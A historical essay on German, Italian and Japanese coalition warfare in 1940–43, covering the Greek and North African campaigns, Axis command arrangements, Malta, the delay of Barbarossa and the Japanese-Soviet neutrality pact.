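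The front then hardly moved. An Italian offensive that began on 9 March 1941 made no headway, as *The German Campaign in Greece (Operation MARITA)* records, and in April Greece still had fourteen divisions in Albania. The usual figures for the whole campaign are nearly 14,000 Italians killed, about 50,000 wounded and 25,000 missing, most of whom were prisoners. Greece had just over 13,000 dead. Thousands more on both sides suffered frostbite.

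For Germany, the worst consequence of the Italian attack was that it gave the British a reason to come to Greece. They occupied the islands of Crete and Lemnos three days after the attack, and their air force began to arrive in southern Greece on 4 November. Hitler believed that British bombers could now reach the Romanian oil fields. German officers thought the Italian plan was wrong from the start, because the important positions were in southern Greece and on Crete rather than along the Albanian border.

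In a letter of 20 November, Hitler complained that he had wanted to ask Mussolini to delay the attack on Greece until a better season, and in any case until after the American presidential election. He also wrote that he had wanted Italy to seize Crete first, and would have suggested using a German parachute division and an airborne division. The letter is good evidence of what the two leaders might have planned together, but Hitler wrote it when the attack had clearly failed and may have exaggerated how helpful he would have been.

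### Egypt and the offer of German tanks

Meanwhile, Italy was fighting a second campaign on its own. Rodolfo Graziani, the commander in Libya, crossed into Egypt in mid-September 1940 with a large but mostly unmotorised army. He advanced about sixty miles to Sidi Barrani and stopped to build up supplies. His next objective, Mersa Matruh, where the British railway ended, was still about eighty miles away.

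The Germans were willing to help. Hitler did not think the Italians could make a decisive drive to the Nile before the autumn of 1941, and he told his army to prepare about one panzer corps for it. When he offered armoured troops at a meeting on the Brenner Pass on 4 October 1940, Mussolini replied that he could take Mersa Matruh without them but might want some tanks for the later advance on Alexandria. Accepting the offer would have meant sharing command in Egypt and perhaps the credit.

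After the failure in Greece, Hitler also became less keen on an offensive in North Africa, and on 4 November he doubted whether one was wise while Italy did not control the Mediterranean. His directive of 12 November made German help conditional on the Italians reaching Mersa Matruh first. The night before, British aircraft had attacked the Italian fleet in harbour at Taranto and put half its battleships out of action.

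Eberhard Weichold, the German admiral attached to the Italian naval staff, wrote late in 1940 that the Italians had deliberately rejected German aid and withheld information about their operations, and that the responsibility was therefore theirs alone. After the war he admitted that the German navy had itself refused to send reinforcements or supplies to the Mediterranean. Krug regards the 1940 account as self-serving, and the German navy's behaviour in July supports this view. But the Italians did put off a German offer of tanks for Egypt.

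When Keitel and Badoglio met at Innsbruck on 14 and 15 November, Badoglio accepted a German air corps for the Mediterranean. When he asked about German relations with the Soviet Union, Keitel avoided the subject. So within three weeks of Mussolini surprising Germany by invading Greece, the Germans were hiding from Italy that they were planning a far larger campaign against the Soviet Union.

The British counter-attacked on 9 December. Their force was never much larger than two divisions, but by early February 1941 it had driven the Italians out of Egypt and eastern Libya and taken about 130,000 prisoners, while losing fewer than 2,000 killed and wounded. Some of the captured weapons went to Greece, which had almost no arms industry. By the spring of 1941 the Greek army, which was fighting the Italians in Albania, relied mainly on these captured stocks for its equipment and ammunition.

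Hitler feared that Italy would collapse if it lost Libya. He had already moved the air corps to Sicily, and in February the first German ground troops reached Tripoli, under General Erwin Rommel. They had orders to protect the city with limited attacks. Rommel soon went far beyond these orders and by April had retaken most of the lost ground. From then on Italy depended on German units to hold Libya, and Mussolini could no longer fight a separate war there.

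### The German rescue in the Balkans

The German plan for Greece grew over the winter. Hitler decided to intervene on 4 November, a week after the Italian attack, and at first planned to occupy only northern Greece, with ten divisions. In December the German air force insisted on taking the whole country, and a new directive called for 24 divisions to assemble in Romania and attack through Bulgaria in March. The directive left the coordination of German and Italian operations to "future discussions". In the meantime, German transport aircraft were to fly about 30,000 Italian soldiers to Albania.

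Germany might have invaded Greece even without Mussolini's blunder. Alexander Papagos, the Greek commander-in-chief, argued after the war that the Germans would have come anyway, to protect the southern flank of their attack on the Soviet Union and to threaten British routes in the eastern Mediterranean. Papagos was answering the German claim that British troops in Greece had forced Hitler to act, so he had an interest in making the invasion look inevitable. But the German plans of early November came so soon after the Italian attack and the British landings that those events must at least have determined the timing.

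German pressure also pushed the Italian navy into an operation that ended in heavy losses. The heads of the two navies met at Merano in February 1941. Erich Raeder, the German chief, wanted attacks on British shipping, while Arturo Riccardi, who had replaced Cavagnari, wanted to preserve his fleet and protect the convoys to Libya. They settled nothing. But Angelo Iachino, the Italian fleet commander, wanted to attack, and he and Weichold eventually persuaded the naval staff to agree to a sweep in the eastern Mediterranean. The British sank three Italian cruisers and two destroyers off Cape Matapan at the end of March. The Italians took the defeat as proof that they had been right to be cautious, while the German naval staff concluded that cooperation would work only under German leadership.

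On 6 April Germany invaded both Yugoslavia and Greece. The Greeks had about 70,000 men facing Bulgaria, and the German plan assumed the campaign in Albania would leave them too few to hold their other borders. The stalled Italian army therefore gave Germany some help by keeping most of the Greek army occupied. Yugoslavia surrendered within two weeks, and the Greek mainland fell by the end of April.

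The Germans asked the Italian navy to use its main fleet as a diversion for the attack on Crete in May. After Matapan, the naval staff refused, and it also declined to send destroyers or torpedo boats. The Germans then left it out of their planning and did not tell it the date. Italian naval headquarters first learned of the invasion, after it had begun, from an intercepted British radio message. However, a few Italian torpedo boats already under a German admiral in the Aegean did escort the small boats carrying German troops to Crete, and the Germans praised them for it.

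### Did the Balkan campaign delay Barbarossa?

Mussolini's attack on Greece did not cost Germany the war in the east, though the late start of Barbarossa can make it seem so. German planners had regarded 15 May 1941 as the earliest possible date for the invasion, because spring floods usually made eastern Poland and western Russia impassable before then. The invasion began on 22 June, more than five weeks later, and the German army came to a halt outside Moscow in December.

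There is good documentary evidence that Hitler postponed Barbarossa because of the Balkans. On 27 March Yugoslav officers overthrew the government that had joined the Tripartite Pact two days earlier. Hitler called his commanders together the same day, ordered them to destroy Yugoslavia, and said that Barbarossa would have to wait up to four weeks. That passage is underlined in the notes of the meeting, according to Defense Media Network, which also quotes the journalist and historian William Shirer's view that the postponement was probably catastrophic. Ewald von Kleist, who led the armour in Yugoslavia and then in Ukraine, later said that most of his tanks had come from the Balkans and needed an overhaul. The 2nd and 5th Panzer Divisions missed the start of the Russian campaign.

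The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld disputes this account. *Hitler's Strategy 1940-41* (Balkan_Dave, 2019), a blog review of van Creveld's book, summarises his conclusion that the invasions of Yugoslavia and Greece caused no delay at all. One argument for this view is that the German army might have needed those weeks of vehicle production anyway, because it was short of lorries in the spring of 1941 and was still equipping divisions with whatever it could find, including captured French vehicles.

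The other argument is about the weather, and the evidence for it is rather weak. Several German generals told the British writer Basil Liddell Hart after the war that the river Bug, which the army had to cross on the first day, was in flood in May and early June, and this has become a popular explanation. Andrew Zapantis, who wrote a book on the Balkan campaign and the invasion of the Soviet Union, checked weather records for the area and found slightly less rain and flooding than normal. He also found no mention of floods by German leaders at the time.

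The order of 27 March explains why Hitler postponed the attack, but his army may not have been ready on 15 May anyway. The shortage of vehicles is a better reason to doubt its readiness than the floods. The shortage also fits Kleist's complaint, since wearing out vehicles in the Greek mountains would do most harm to an army that already had too few. The Balkan campaign therefore probably delayed the attack, though perhaps by less than the full five weeks, and it is hard to say whether an earlier start would have been enough to take Moscow.

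Mussolini's share of the blame for delaying Barbarossa is even smaller. Hitler had expected to finish the Greek campaign before invading the Soviet Union, and postponed the invasion only after the coup in Belgrade. Italy's part in this was indirect. Germany had pressed Yugoslavia to join the Tripartite Pact partly to secure its flank for the attack on Greece, and this pressure provoked the coup.

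### Who could give orders

Once German and Italian forces were fighting in the same places, they needed a way to decide who was in charge. Krug, drawing on a comparison of Germany's coalitions in the two world wars by the American historians R. L. DiNardo and Daniel Hughes, holds that a coalition works only if planning and command take account of every member's interests, however small its contribution. This is difficult when one ally is much stronger, and in the Mediterranean German forces were supposed to fight under Italian command even though Germany was the stronger ally.

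Neither Italy nor Germany coordinated its own armed services well. Until 1941 the Italian general staff could only draw up outlines, while the army, navy and air force made their own plans. In June 1941 Ugo Cavallero, who had replaced Badoglio after the failure in Greece, turned the Comando Supremo into a headquarters that could give orders to all three services. In Germany, Keitel's high command could pass on Hitler's orders but had no authority of its own. If the German navy and air force disagreed, only Hitler could decide.

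The table shows the main arrangements as they stood from the end of 1941.

| Commander or force | Formal position | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Comando Supremo | Directed the Italian army, navy and air force | Mussolini intervened from day to day, and the services guarded their own chains of command |
| Rommel, in North Africa | Served under an Italian commander | Could appeal over his head to Hitler |
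| Albert Kesselring, German commander-in-chief in the south | Commanded German air and naval forces in the Mediterranean; answered to Mussolini through the Comando Supremo | Could only coordinate with most Italian forces, and did not control Rommel's campaign or the organisation of convoys |
| German Naval Command Italy | Answered to the German navy, the Italian navy and Kesselring | Had three superiors |

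The German air corps that arrived in Sicily at the end of 1940 had already shown how such an arrangement could fail. It needed the Italian air staff's approval for each attack, but this was a formality, and its real orders came from the German air force. Neither the Italian army and navy nor the German liaison officers in Rome could assign it tasks. The liaison officers had only limited access to the operations rooms and heard about most operations afterwards. Weichold thought that both sides used liaison staffs mainly to learn as much as possible about the other's plans while revealing nothing of their own.

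Kesselring's appointment in December 1941 could have put all German and Italian naval and air forces in the theatre under one commander. Hermann Göring wanted a German air marshal in that role, but the Italian services refused, the navy most strongly, and Kesselring got a much weaker post. He had some influence over Italian air squadrons that protected convoys, but none over Italian naval operations. Raeder and Riccardi met on friendly terms at Garmisch in January 1942 and left command off the agenda.

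Weichold wrote after the war that the lack of a unified command was the most serious Axis mistake in the Mediterranean. He was not neutral, because the only unified command he could imagine was a German one. The Italians had reason to resist that, because the German navy had already considered placing its officers throughout the Italian fleet and leaving the Italian officers only nominally in charge. An Italian commander with real authority over Rommel might have been a fairer solution, but Hitler would certainly not have accepted it.

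The British did their best to encourage this mistrust, according to Krug. They were reading enemy signals, and before attacking a convoy they sent a reconnaissance aircraft over it so that the attack would seem to follow from the sighting. When Axis officers began to wonder how the British found so many convoys, the Germans blamed Italian traitors and the Italians blamed the Germans. Neither suspected that the British had broken their ciphers.

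German and Italian forces got on better at lower levels. Senior Italian destroyer captains sometimes placed themselves under the one German destroyer in the Mediterranean, which let them escape the rigid timetables of their own naval staff. In August 1942, German and Italian torpedo boats attacked the same British convoy on the same night, though without a common plan. Hammond (2026), in *Revisiting the Nazi-Fascist Military Alliance*, finds that across the Mediterranean war, relations between the high commands became "increasingly toxic" while tactical and technical cooperation grew closer and more effective. This corrects accounts that describe only quarrels, but officers at sea could not decide the campaign's aims, which their superiors had to settle in 1942.

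### Malta or Egypt

British aircraft, submarines and ships based on Malta attacked the convoys that supplied Rommel. By the spring of 1942 German and Italian bombing had largely neutralised the island, and the Axis could either invade it or use the respite to attack Egypt.

Hitler and Mussolini met near Salzburg on 29 and 30 April and agreed that Rommel would take Tobruk, in eastern Libya, and then pause while German and Italian forces captured Malta. Rommel would advance to the Suez Canal only after Malta had fallen. A combined German and Italian staff began to plan the Malta landing. Krug calls this the only case of combined planning for an operation in the Mediterranean war, and it was probably as close as Germany and Italy came to a joint strategy.

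Japan also wanted the island taken. Labanca finds that the Japanese repeatedly stressed its strategic importance to the Italians during the first half of 1942, but that this did not improve the Italian view of the alliance. The Italians wanted supplies from Japan more than advice, and Japan could contribute nothing to a landing in the central Mediterranean.

Axis forces captured Tobruk on 21 June, along with more than 30,000 prisoners and large stocks of fuel and food. Rommel wanted to go on, arguing that the British army in Egypt was in disorder and that a pause would give it time to recover. His Italian superior ordered him to keep to the plan. Rommel appealed to Hitler, who asked Mussolini to lift the restriction. Mussolini quickly agreed. Kesselring and Cavallero had both wanted to take Malta first, but neither could overrule Rommel once the two dictators had sided with him.

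Rommel shared responsibility for this with others. Hitler had told Raeder on 15 June, six days before Tobruk fell, that he saw no possibility of invading Malta during the summer offensive in Russia. He also had doubts because of the losses his airborne troops had suffered on Crete. According to the foreword to the Department of the Army's *The German Campaigns in the Balkans (Spring 1941)*, these were so heavy that the Germans never again used airborne troops in large numbers for a landing. The Germans did not trust the Italians to take Malta alone, and were not interested enough to send strong forces of their own. Riccardi had said in January that the invasion would take place only in favourable conditions. So both governments had agreed to a plan that neither wanted very much, and Rommel's victory gave them a respectable reason to drop it.

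Rommel's case for pursuing the British had some merit, since they were retreating fast and he had captured enough supplies to follow them for a while. He reached El Alamein, about sixty miles from Alexandria, where the British stopped him in July. In August they fought a convoy through to Malta. German and Italian attacks sank most of its ships, but the damaged tanker *Ohio* reached the island with about two months' fuel, and forces based there could soon threaten the Axis supply route again.

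Krug believes that taking Malta could have altered the war in the Mediterranean. Van Creveld is more sceptical. In *Supplying War* (1977), he argues that Rommel's greater problem was the small capacity of the Libyan ports and the very long road from them to the front. Taking Malta would not have shortened that road, but it would have saved ships and fuel that Italy could not replace, so the original plan to take the island was probably the better one. Even with a more reliable supply line, though, the army might still have been too far from its ports.

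Historians also disagree about how much a German and Italian victory in the Mediterranean would have achieved. Weichold thought Germany had missed a chance to defeat Britain there in 1941. Gerhard Schreiber, a German naval historian who worked in both countries' archives, replied that this overstates the importance of the Mediterranean for Britain's survival and ignores Hitler's determination to conquer territory in the east. Krug judges that the Axis would very probably have won control of the sea if the two countries had overcome their rivalries in time. But the rivalries came from differences in what they wanted. Italy needed Germany to send most of its spare aircraft, fuel and shipping to the Mediterranean, while Hitler wanted to send only enough to keep Italy in the war.

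In November 1942 the British broke through at El Alamein, and British and American troops landed in Morocco and Algeria. The Axis had expected a landing somewhere in French North Africa but had made no plan to meet one. Hitler and Mussolini could have withdrawn their forces, but they sent more of their best troops to Tunisia, where more than 200,000 German and Italian soldiers surrendered in May 1943.

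Closer integration came only in these last months. In March 1943 Karl Dönitz, Raeder's successor, persuaded the Italians to accept a German operations staff inside their naval headquarters that shared responsibility for convoys to Africa. German officers also took control of loading in the ports. Mussolini, who had kept the Germans out of his war in 1940 because he hoped to win it himself, let them into his naval headquarters because Italy could no longer supply its army in Tunisia without them.

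## Japan's neutrality pact with the Soviet Union and the German invasion, 1941

In early March 1941, Hitler issued Directive No. 24, which ordered his armed forces to get Japan to attack the British in the Far East as soon as possible. He also forbade them to mention Barbarossa, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, which began three and a half months later. Japan signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union on 13 April.

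### Directive No. 24

The directive survives in translation as a Nuremberg trial document, *Basic Order No. 24 regarding collaboration with Japan* (1941). It came from the armed forces high command (OKW) and bears Keitel's name. It defines the common aim as "forcing England to the ground quickly" and so keeping the United States out of the war. Japan could best contribute by taking Singapore, the main British base in the region. Japan should also seize the territories whose raw materials it needed, but attack American bases only if war with the United States could not be prevented.

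Parts of the directive look like the beginning of a joint strategy. It named a first enemy and made the German navy responsible for coordinating the two countries' plans. It also told all three services to share their combat experience and technical knowledge generously, even if Japan gave little in return. But it set no date for operational talks, and it confined the Tripartite Pact's military commissions to questions that concerned all three powers equally, mainly economic warfare.

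The directive's last paragraph says that the Japanese "must not be given any intimation of the Barbarossa operation". German diplomats were therefore supposed to persuade Japan without one of their best arguments, since the directive also claims that Barbarossa would create especially good conditions for a Japanese attack. On one copy, someone wrote "slightly exaggerated" beside that claim. According to the transcript published by PHDN (1945), the American prosecutor who read the directive to the court assumed that the note came from the German naval war staff, which had received the copy.

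Hitler had several reasons for the secrecy. Dülffer explains that he and Ribbentrop thought Germany could win alone and that Japanese participation would only complicate things. Tajima adds that Hitler saw the coming war as a racial struggle that the Germanic peoples should fight by themselves, and that he expected it to last weeks or months. He may also have feared a leak. Matsuoka, the Japanese foreign minister, told him on 4 April that he trusted German discretion but could not vouch for Japan's.

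### Matsuoka in Berlin

Matsuoka left Japan on 12 March and travelled to Europe across Siberia. He stopped in Moscow on 24 March and saw Molotov and Stalin. Afterwards he told the German ambassador, Friedrich Werner von der Schulenburg, that he had raised the "fundamental problems" between Japan and the Soviet Union and had asked the Russians not to answer until he came back. Schulenburg doubted that Matsuoka had told him everything. Schulenburg's telegrams and the German minutes of the Berlin talks are in ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*.

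The talks with Matsuoka began on 27 March, the day of the coup in Belgrade, and Hitler called Ribbentrop away during the first one. Hitler and Ribbentrop both wanted Japan to attack Singapore. Hitler told Matsuoka that Japan would never have a better moment, because Britain was busy in Europe, the United States had barely begun to arm, and 150 German divisions on the Soviet border would keep the Soviet Union from intervening. Ribbentrop thought that the capture of Singapore would probably keep the Americans neutral, as Roosevelt would not risk his fleet in Japanese waters. He asked for maps of Singapore so that Hitler could advise on the assault.

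Matsuoka agreed enthusiastically but promised nothing on behalf of his government. He said he had wanted Japan to attack Singapore before it joined the Tripartite Pact but had failed to persuade his colleagues. Naval officers he knew expected the attack to take three months, and he had doubled their estimate to be safe. The Japanese navy feared that the American fleet would refuse battle and that a war with the United States might therefore last five years or more.

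Matsuoka asked the Germans to keep his remarks about Singapore secret from his own government, because he said his cabinet colleagues would try to remove him if they heard of them. If the emperor or the service ministers asked, he planned to say that Singapore had come up only as a hypothetical question. Hitler and Ribbentrop were therefore making plans with a man who could not commit Japan to them, much as Ribbentrop had done with Oshima in 1939.

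### What each side said about the Soviet Union

The Germans did hint at war in the east. Ribbentrop described relations with Moscow as "correct, to be sure, but not very friendly". He said that Germany would crush the Soviet Union within a few months if it ever became a threat, and that most of the German army was already on the eastern border. On 29 March he said that Matsuoka could not report to the emperor that a German-Soviet war was inconceivable. He called it "not probable" but possible. When Matsuoka suggested renewing the Anti-Comintern Pact, which was due to expire that autumn, Ribbentrop replied that the situation would certainly be clearer by October.

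Hitler had ordered preparations for the attack in December and meant to launch it that spring. But the warnings Matsuoka received all presented war as depending on what Stalin did next, and Ribbentrop said he did not expect Stalin to act unwisely. Matsuoka could reasonably have concluded that Germany was watching a difficult neighbour and would fight if provoked.

On 28 March Matsuoka asked Ribbentrop whether Hitler had ever considered an alliance between Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. Ribbentrop falsely denied it and said that such a union was as impossible as one between fire and water. Four months earlier he had handed Molotov a draft agreement for a bloc of these three powers and Italy. In the same conversation with Matsuoka, he admitted that the Soviet Union would have joined the Tripartite Pact if Germany had accepted its conditions.

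The minutes slightly complicate Miyake's view, reported by Kagatani, that Matsuoka could not tell Ribbentrop's policy from Hitler's. Ribbentrop, the supposed friend of Moscow, gave most of the warnings, and Matsuoka kept asking him for details. Matsuoka probably sensed that relations were bad but had no way to tell that Hitler had already made up his mind.

Matsuoka was slow to tell the Germans about his plans for a pact with the Soviet Union. On 27 March he gave Hitler a long account of his meeting with Stalin, whom he had lectured on the "moral communism" of the Japanese. The minutes contain no mention of a treaty. The next day he asked Ribbentrop whether he should stay longer in Moscow on his way home to negotiate a non-aggression or neutrality pact. Ribbentrop advised him to avoid the subject if possible. On 29 March Matsuoka disclosed that Japan had already proposed a non-aggression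 pact and that Molotov had offered a neutrality agreement instead. Matsuoka also said he hoped to buy the northern half of Sakhalin for its oil. Ribbentrop recommended a "purely formal, superficial handling" of these matters.

The Germans knew two weeks in advance that Matsuoka, Japan's foreign minister, might sign a treaty with the country they were going to attack. They could not explain why he shouldn't without revealing Barbarossa, and vague advice was not enough to stop him. Ribbentrop also told him that if Germany had to strike the Soviet Union, Japan would help most by staying out and going ahead with the attack on Singapore. Matsuoka wanted to move south, so this was practically a reason to secure the northern border.

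On 4 April, after Matsuoka had visited Rome, Hitler also promised him that Germany would act at once if Japan came into conflict with the United States, whichever ally the Americans confronted first. The Tripartite Pact required its members to help an ally only if it was attacked. Hitler did not want war with the United States, but he was offering Japan more than the pact required, while still concealing his plans to invade the Soviet Union.

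### The signing in Moscow

Negotiations in Moscow nearly failed over Sakhalin. By 9 April Matsuoka had given up the non-aggression pact and the purchase of northern Sakhalin, and was asking only for neutrality. Molotov still demanded that Japan surrender its oil and coal concessions there. The Soviet government had made the same demand in November as a condition of joining the four-power bloc. Matsuoka said he would rather leave without an agreement, and went sightseeing in Leningrad.

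Stalin dropped the demand on the evening of 12 April. According to Matsuoka, Stalin complained that the Japanese minister was choking him, and mimed it. In return, Matsuoka promised in writing to do his best to get the concessions abolished. The next day Matsuoka told Schulenburg that Ribbentrop had agreed he probably could not avoid discussing a pact. This stretched Ribbentrop's advice, which was to keep the discussions superficial.

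ibiblio's *Soviet-Japanese Neutrality and Denunciation* reproduces the pact, which has four short articles:

- **Article 1** committed the two countries to peaceful and friendly relations and to respect for each other's territory.
- **Article 2** required each to stay neutral throughout any conflict in which the other became "the object of hostilities" by one or more third powers.
- **Article 3** set a term of five years. The pact would renew itself for another five unless one party denounced it a year before it expired.
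- **Article 4** dealt with ratification.

In a separate declaration, the Soviet Union promised to respect the territory of Manchukuo, and Japan promised the same for the Mongolian People's Republic, a Soviet client.

Article 2 clearly applied to the coming German invasion, since the Soviet Union would be the object of hostilities. It applied less clearly to a Japanese attack on the United States, because Japan would then have started the war. The neutrality pact had no clause protecting Japan's obligations under the Tripartite Pact. Matsuoka told Schulenburg that he had not raised the matter because the Russians had not. The Tripartite Pact exempted the Soviet Union, so he could fairly say that he had broken no promise to Germany.

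The pact gave Japan some security in the north for an advance south. Matsuoka also expected it to discourage Chiang Kai-shek and strengthen Japan's position against Britain and the United States. Konoe, the prime minister, said it had "epoch-making significance", according to a diary entry in Academia Sinica's *15th april 1941* (1941). For the Soviet government, the pact lowered the risk of a war on two fronts as Germany overran the Balkans. The Soviets had signed a friendship treaty with Yugoslavia a week earlier, and Germany had invaded the country almost immediately.

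Stalin was still trying to keep on good terms with Germany. He and Molotov turned up unexpectedly at the station to see Matsuoka off. Stalin looked for Schulenburg in the crowd, put an arm round his shoulders and told him that the two countries must remain friends. He seems to have hoped that the Germans would see the new pact as bringing him closer to their alliance.

Hitler told Admiral Raeder on 20 April that he was content with the pact, because Japan would now leave Vladivostok alone and might attack Singapore. His reaction was consistent with Directive No. 24, but it assumed that Germany would not need Japanese help against the Soviet Union.

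### Japan's choice after 22 June

Germany invaded the Soviet Union without formally notifying Japan. The Germans had given clearer hints shortly beforehand, and Oshima, again ambassador in Berlin, had passed on a warning in early June that many in Tokyo did not believe. Konoe later called the invasion Germany's second betrayal, after the pact with Stalin in 1939. Tajima argues that it also made the Tripartite Pact nearly worthless to Japan, because the Soviet Union could no longer be brought into it and the German army would be too busy in the east to frighten the Americans. On his account, Japan had a chance to let the alliance lapse and concentrate on its talks with the United States, but did not take it.

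Japan's leaders argued about where to attack. Matsuoka, who had signed the neutrality pact ten weeks before, now wanted to break it. He expected Germany to win quickly and thought Japan could claim a share of the gains only if it fought. Defeating the Soviet Union would also remove the threat to Manchuria for good, and he believed diplomacy could hold off the Americans in the meantime. He warned that advancing south might lead to war with Britain and the United States. In March he had told Hitler that Japan must seize Singapore, so he had changed his position sharply, but his case was reasonable. The Soviet Union was never again so weak, and the southern advance did lead to war with Britain and the United States.

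The army and navy chiefs had good objections to joining Germany's attack on the Soviet Union. Much of the army was in China, and the forces in Manchuria would need weeks to prepare. The Soviet army had beaten them at Nomonhan two years earlier, and it still had large forces in the Far East. Above all, Japan was short of oil, rubber and tin, and eastern Siberia could not supply them in the quantities that Southeast Asia could. The navy had little to gain from a war in the north, which the army would mostly have fought. Many officers preferred to wait until Germany had nearly won and then take Siberia with little fighting.

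On 25 June the government and the high command decided to occupy southern Indochina. The Imperial Conference of 2 July, a formal meeting of ministers and service chiefs before the emperor, approved a policy that postponed the larger choice. Japan would advance southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. It would also secretly prepare for war with the Soviet Union and attack if the German campaign went well enough.

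The army then began a mobilisation, which it called special manoeuvres. Over the summer it increased the Kwantung Army, its force in Manchuria, from between 300,000 and 400,000 men to about 700,000. The planners wanted to wait until the Soviet Union had moved about half of its roughly thirty Far Eastern divisions west, but they had to attack by early September to avoid fighting in the Siberian winter. The Soviet garrison shrank much more slowly than they had hoped, and on 9 August the general staff gave up on attacking that year.

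Konoe's cabinet had resigned in mid-July and returned on 18 July without Matsuoka. Japanese troops entered southern Indochina on 28 July, and four days later the United States, which had supplied most of Japan's oil, stopped all oil exports to the country. Taking the southern oilfields then became much more urgent for Japan than attacking Siberia.

### Hitler's offer to Oshima

German policy towards Japan had also changed by then. Within days of the invasion, Ribbentrop was asking Japan to attack the Soviet Union, and on 10 July he told Ott, his ambassador in Tokyo, that he hoped the two armies would meet on the Trans-Siberian Railway before winter. On 14 July Hitler told Oshima that the United States and the Soviet Union threatened both Germany and Japan, which "had to annihilate them in joint action". According to Dülffer, Hitler wanted Japan's help first to defeat the Soviet Union and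 then to crush Britain and the United States.

Dülffer regards this as the two powers' only real opportunity for a global strategy, and thinks a Japanese attack would have greatly reduced the Soviet Union's chances of survival. But the Japanese government had settled its policy twelve days earlier, and its army was only starting to mobilise. Even if Konoe had accepted at once, the Kwantung Army could hardly have attacked before the end of August.

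Hitler offered Japan a share in the victory over the Soviet Union when he thought he had almost won, but Oshima had no authority to accept. By the time the German army began to suffer serious setbacks, Hitler had returned to his earlier doubts about a close military alliance with Japan, although Ribbentrop kept asking Japan to attack.

Germany advised Japan in March to leave the Soviet Union alone, then in July asked it to attack. If Hitler had told Matsuoka about Barbarossa in the spring, Japan might have declined to sign the neutrality pact and begun preparing its army in Manchuria earlier. Whether it would have attacked is less clear, because it would have faced the same shortages of oil and troops. The pact itself was probably a minor obstacle. Matsuoka, who signed it, was the minister most eager to break it, and the Imperial Conference was prepared to ignore it if the Soviet Union looked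 close to collapse.

### The Soviet divisions that went west

Japanese neutrality allowed the Soviet government to move troops from the Far East to fight Germany. According to a widely quoted estimate, about eighteen divisions, 1,700 tanks and more than 1,500 aircraft went west from Siberia and the Far East in 1941. Some of these divisions fought in front of Moscow in the autumn and winter, when the Soviet army had few trained reserves.

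Popular accounts often credit these transfers to Richard Sorge, a German journalist in Tokyo who spied for the Soviet Union. He was friendly with Ott, and his colleague Hotsumi Ozaki had contacts close to Konoe. In mid-September Sorge reported that Japan would not attack that year. His report was accurate, but it cannot explain all the transfers. An army from the region east of Lake Baikal had started moving west before the German invasion, and more divisions followed over the summer, while the Japanese build-up was still under way. The crisis at the front would probably have forced Stalin to risk some transfers anyway. Sorge's report, along with other intelligence, may have made him more willing to send further divisions in October.

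The Soviet command replaced many of the departing divisions with newly raised ones, and it kept hundreds of thousands of men facing Manchuria for the rest of the war. The Kwantung Army thus helped Germany somewhat by keeping these troops in the east. Neither ally had planned this, and the Germans could not tell how much difference it made.

### The supply route through Vladivostok

American aid to the Soviet Union also depended on Japan. From 1941 to 1945 the United States sent the Soviets about 17.5 million long tons of cargo. About 8.2 million tons, or 47 per cent, crossed the Pacific to Vladivostok and other ports in the Soviet Far East. This was about twice as much as went through Iran, the next largest route. Most of the Pacific cargo then travelled to European Russia by rail.

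Once Japan was at war with the United States, American ships could no longer use the Pacific route to the Soviet Union, so Soviet ships carried the cargo. The United States had transferred many of these ships to the Soviet flag. They sailed through waters that Japan controlled, and the Japanese navy could have stopped nearly all of them but detained only a few. The ships carried mainly food, fuel, lorries, railway equipment and machinery, while weapons went by other routes. This made it easier for Japan to tolerate the traffic, but food and lorries were very useful to an army fighting Germany.

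Despite repeated German protests, Japan let ships carrying American cargo to the Soviet Union pass, mainly because it couldn't risk making another enemy. According to Shoji's *Japanese Strategy in the Final Phase of the Pacific War*, Japan's leaders resolved in January 1942 to keep the peace with the Soviet Union and to prevent it from moving closer to the United States and Britain. If Japan had sunk the ships, Stalin might have gone to war or allowed American bombers to use bases near Vladivostok, within reach of Japanese cities. The policy was sensible for Japan, but it meant that nearly half of the American cargo for the Soviet Union, Germany's main enemy on land, passed Japan unharmed.

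An official at the Japanese army ministry thought it would be better if Germany and the Soviet Union kept fighting for a while, because peace between them would make Japan's northern border dangerous again. Japan was then conquering Southeast Asia and needed the Soviet army to be busy elsewhere. Some Japanese officers were therefore content at that stage for the war to continue, although the case for the southern advance had rested partly on a quick German victory.

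### Japan as a peacemaker

Other Japanese leaders wanted to end the German-Soviet war by negotiation. In November 1941, shortly before Japan attacked the United States, the government and the high command adopted a plan for winning the coming war. It relied largely on Germany and Italy to defeat Britain, after which the Americans might lose the will to fight. If Germany and the Soviet Union were willing to make peace, Japan would bring the Soviet Union into the alliance and let it expand towards India and Iran. This revived the four-power bloc that Hitler had abandoned almost exactly a year earlier.

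Shigenori Togo, the foreign minister when the Pacific war began, pressed for Japan to mediate between Germany and the Soviet Union, but in March 1942 the army had a sentence added to the war plan ruling this out. Later that year some of the general staff changed their minds, hoping that a settlement would free Germany to defeat Britain. In December, officials drafted guidelines that envisaged talks by March 1943.

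Hitler rejected any peace with the Soviet Union, and the Japanese foreign and navy ministries also had objections. They feared that Germany would want something in return, such as an attack on the Soviet Union or a larger naval effort in the Indian Ocean. The fear was reasonable, because Germany was already asking Japan to attack the Soviet Union. These requests became frequent after the German defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, but Japan was by then preparing for an American counter-offensive and turned them down.

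Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, also briefly considered attacking the Soviet Union. After the German and Italian surrender in Tunisia in May 1943, he suggested to his foreign minister, Mamoru Shigemitsu, that Japan might have to do so to win a decisive victory on at least one front. Shigemitsu told him it was impossible. The conversation appears in Shigemitsu's papers, which Tajima uses in *The Japanese Perspective on Germany's War*.

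Shigemitsu preferred mediation. In September 1943, less than two weeks after Italy surrendered, he told Stahmer, now the German ambassador in Tokyo, that Germany no longer had to consider Italian wishes and could offer the Soviet Union access to the Mediterranean in return for peace. Hitler had no interest in this either. Tajima and Shoji both conclude that the Japanese misunderstood Germany's war in the east. They treated it as a territorial dispute that an exchange could settle, whereas Hitler was fighting to destroy the Soviet state.

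Stalin had no more reason than Hitler to accept a separate peace. His armies were advancing by the second half of 1943, and a deal with Germany would have ended his alliance with Britain and the United States. The Soviet government refused Japanese offers to send a special envoy in 1943 and again in 1944. Naotake Sato, the Japanese ambassador in Moscow, warned his superiors that they would never persuade the Soviet government to change its plans to suit Japan.

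Ribbentrop showed some interest in a settlement as Germany's position worsened, but Hitler still refused. Japan's motives had also changed. By the spring of 1943 its army planners were less hopeful that a German-Soviet peace would bring victory, and more worried that Germany would make peace with Britain and the United States and leave Japan to fight alone.

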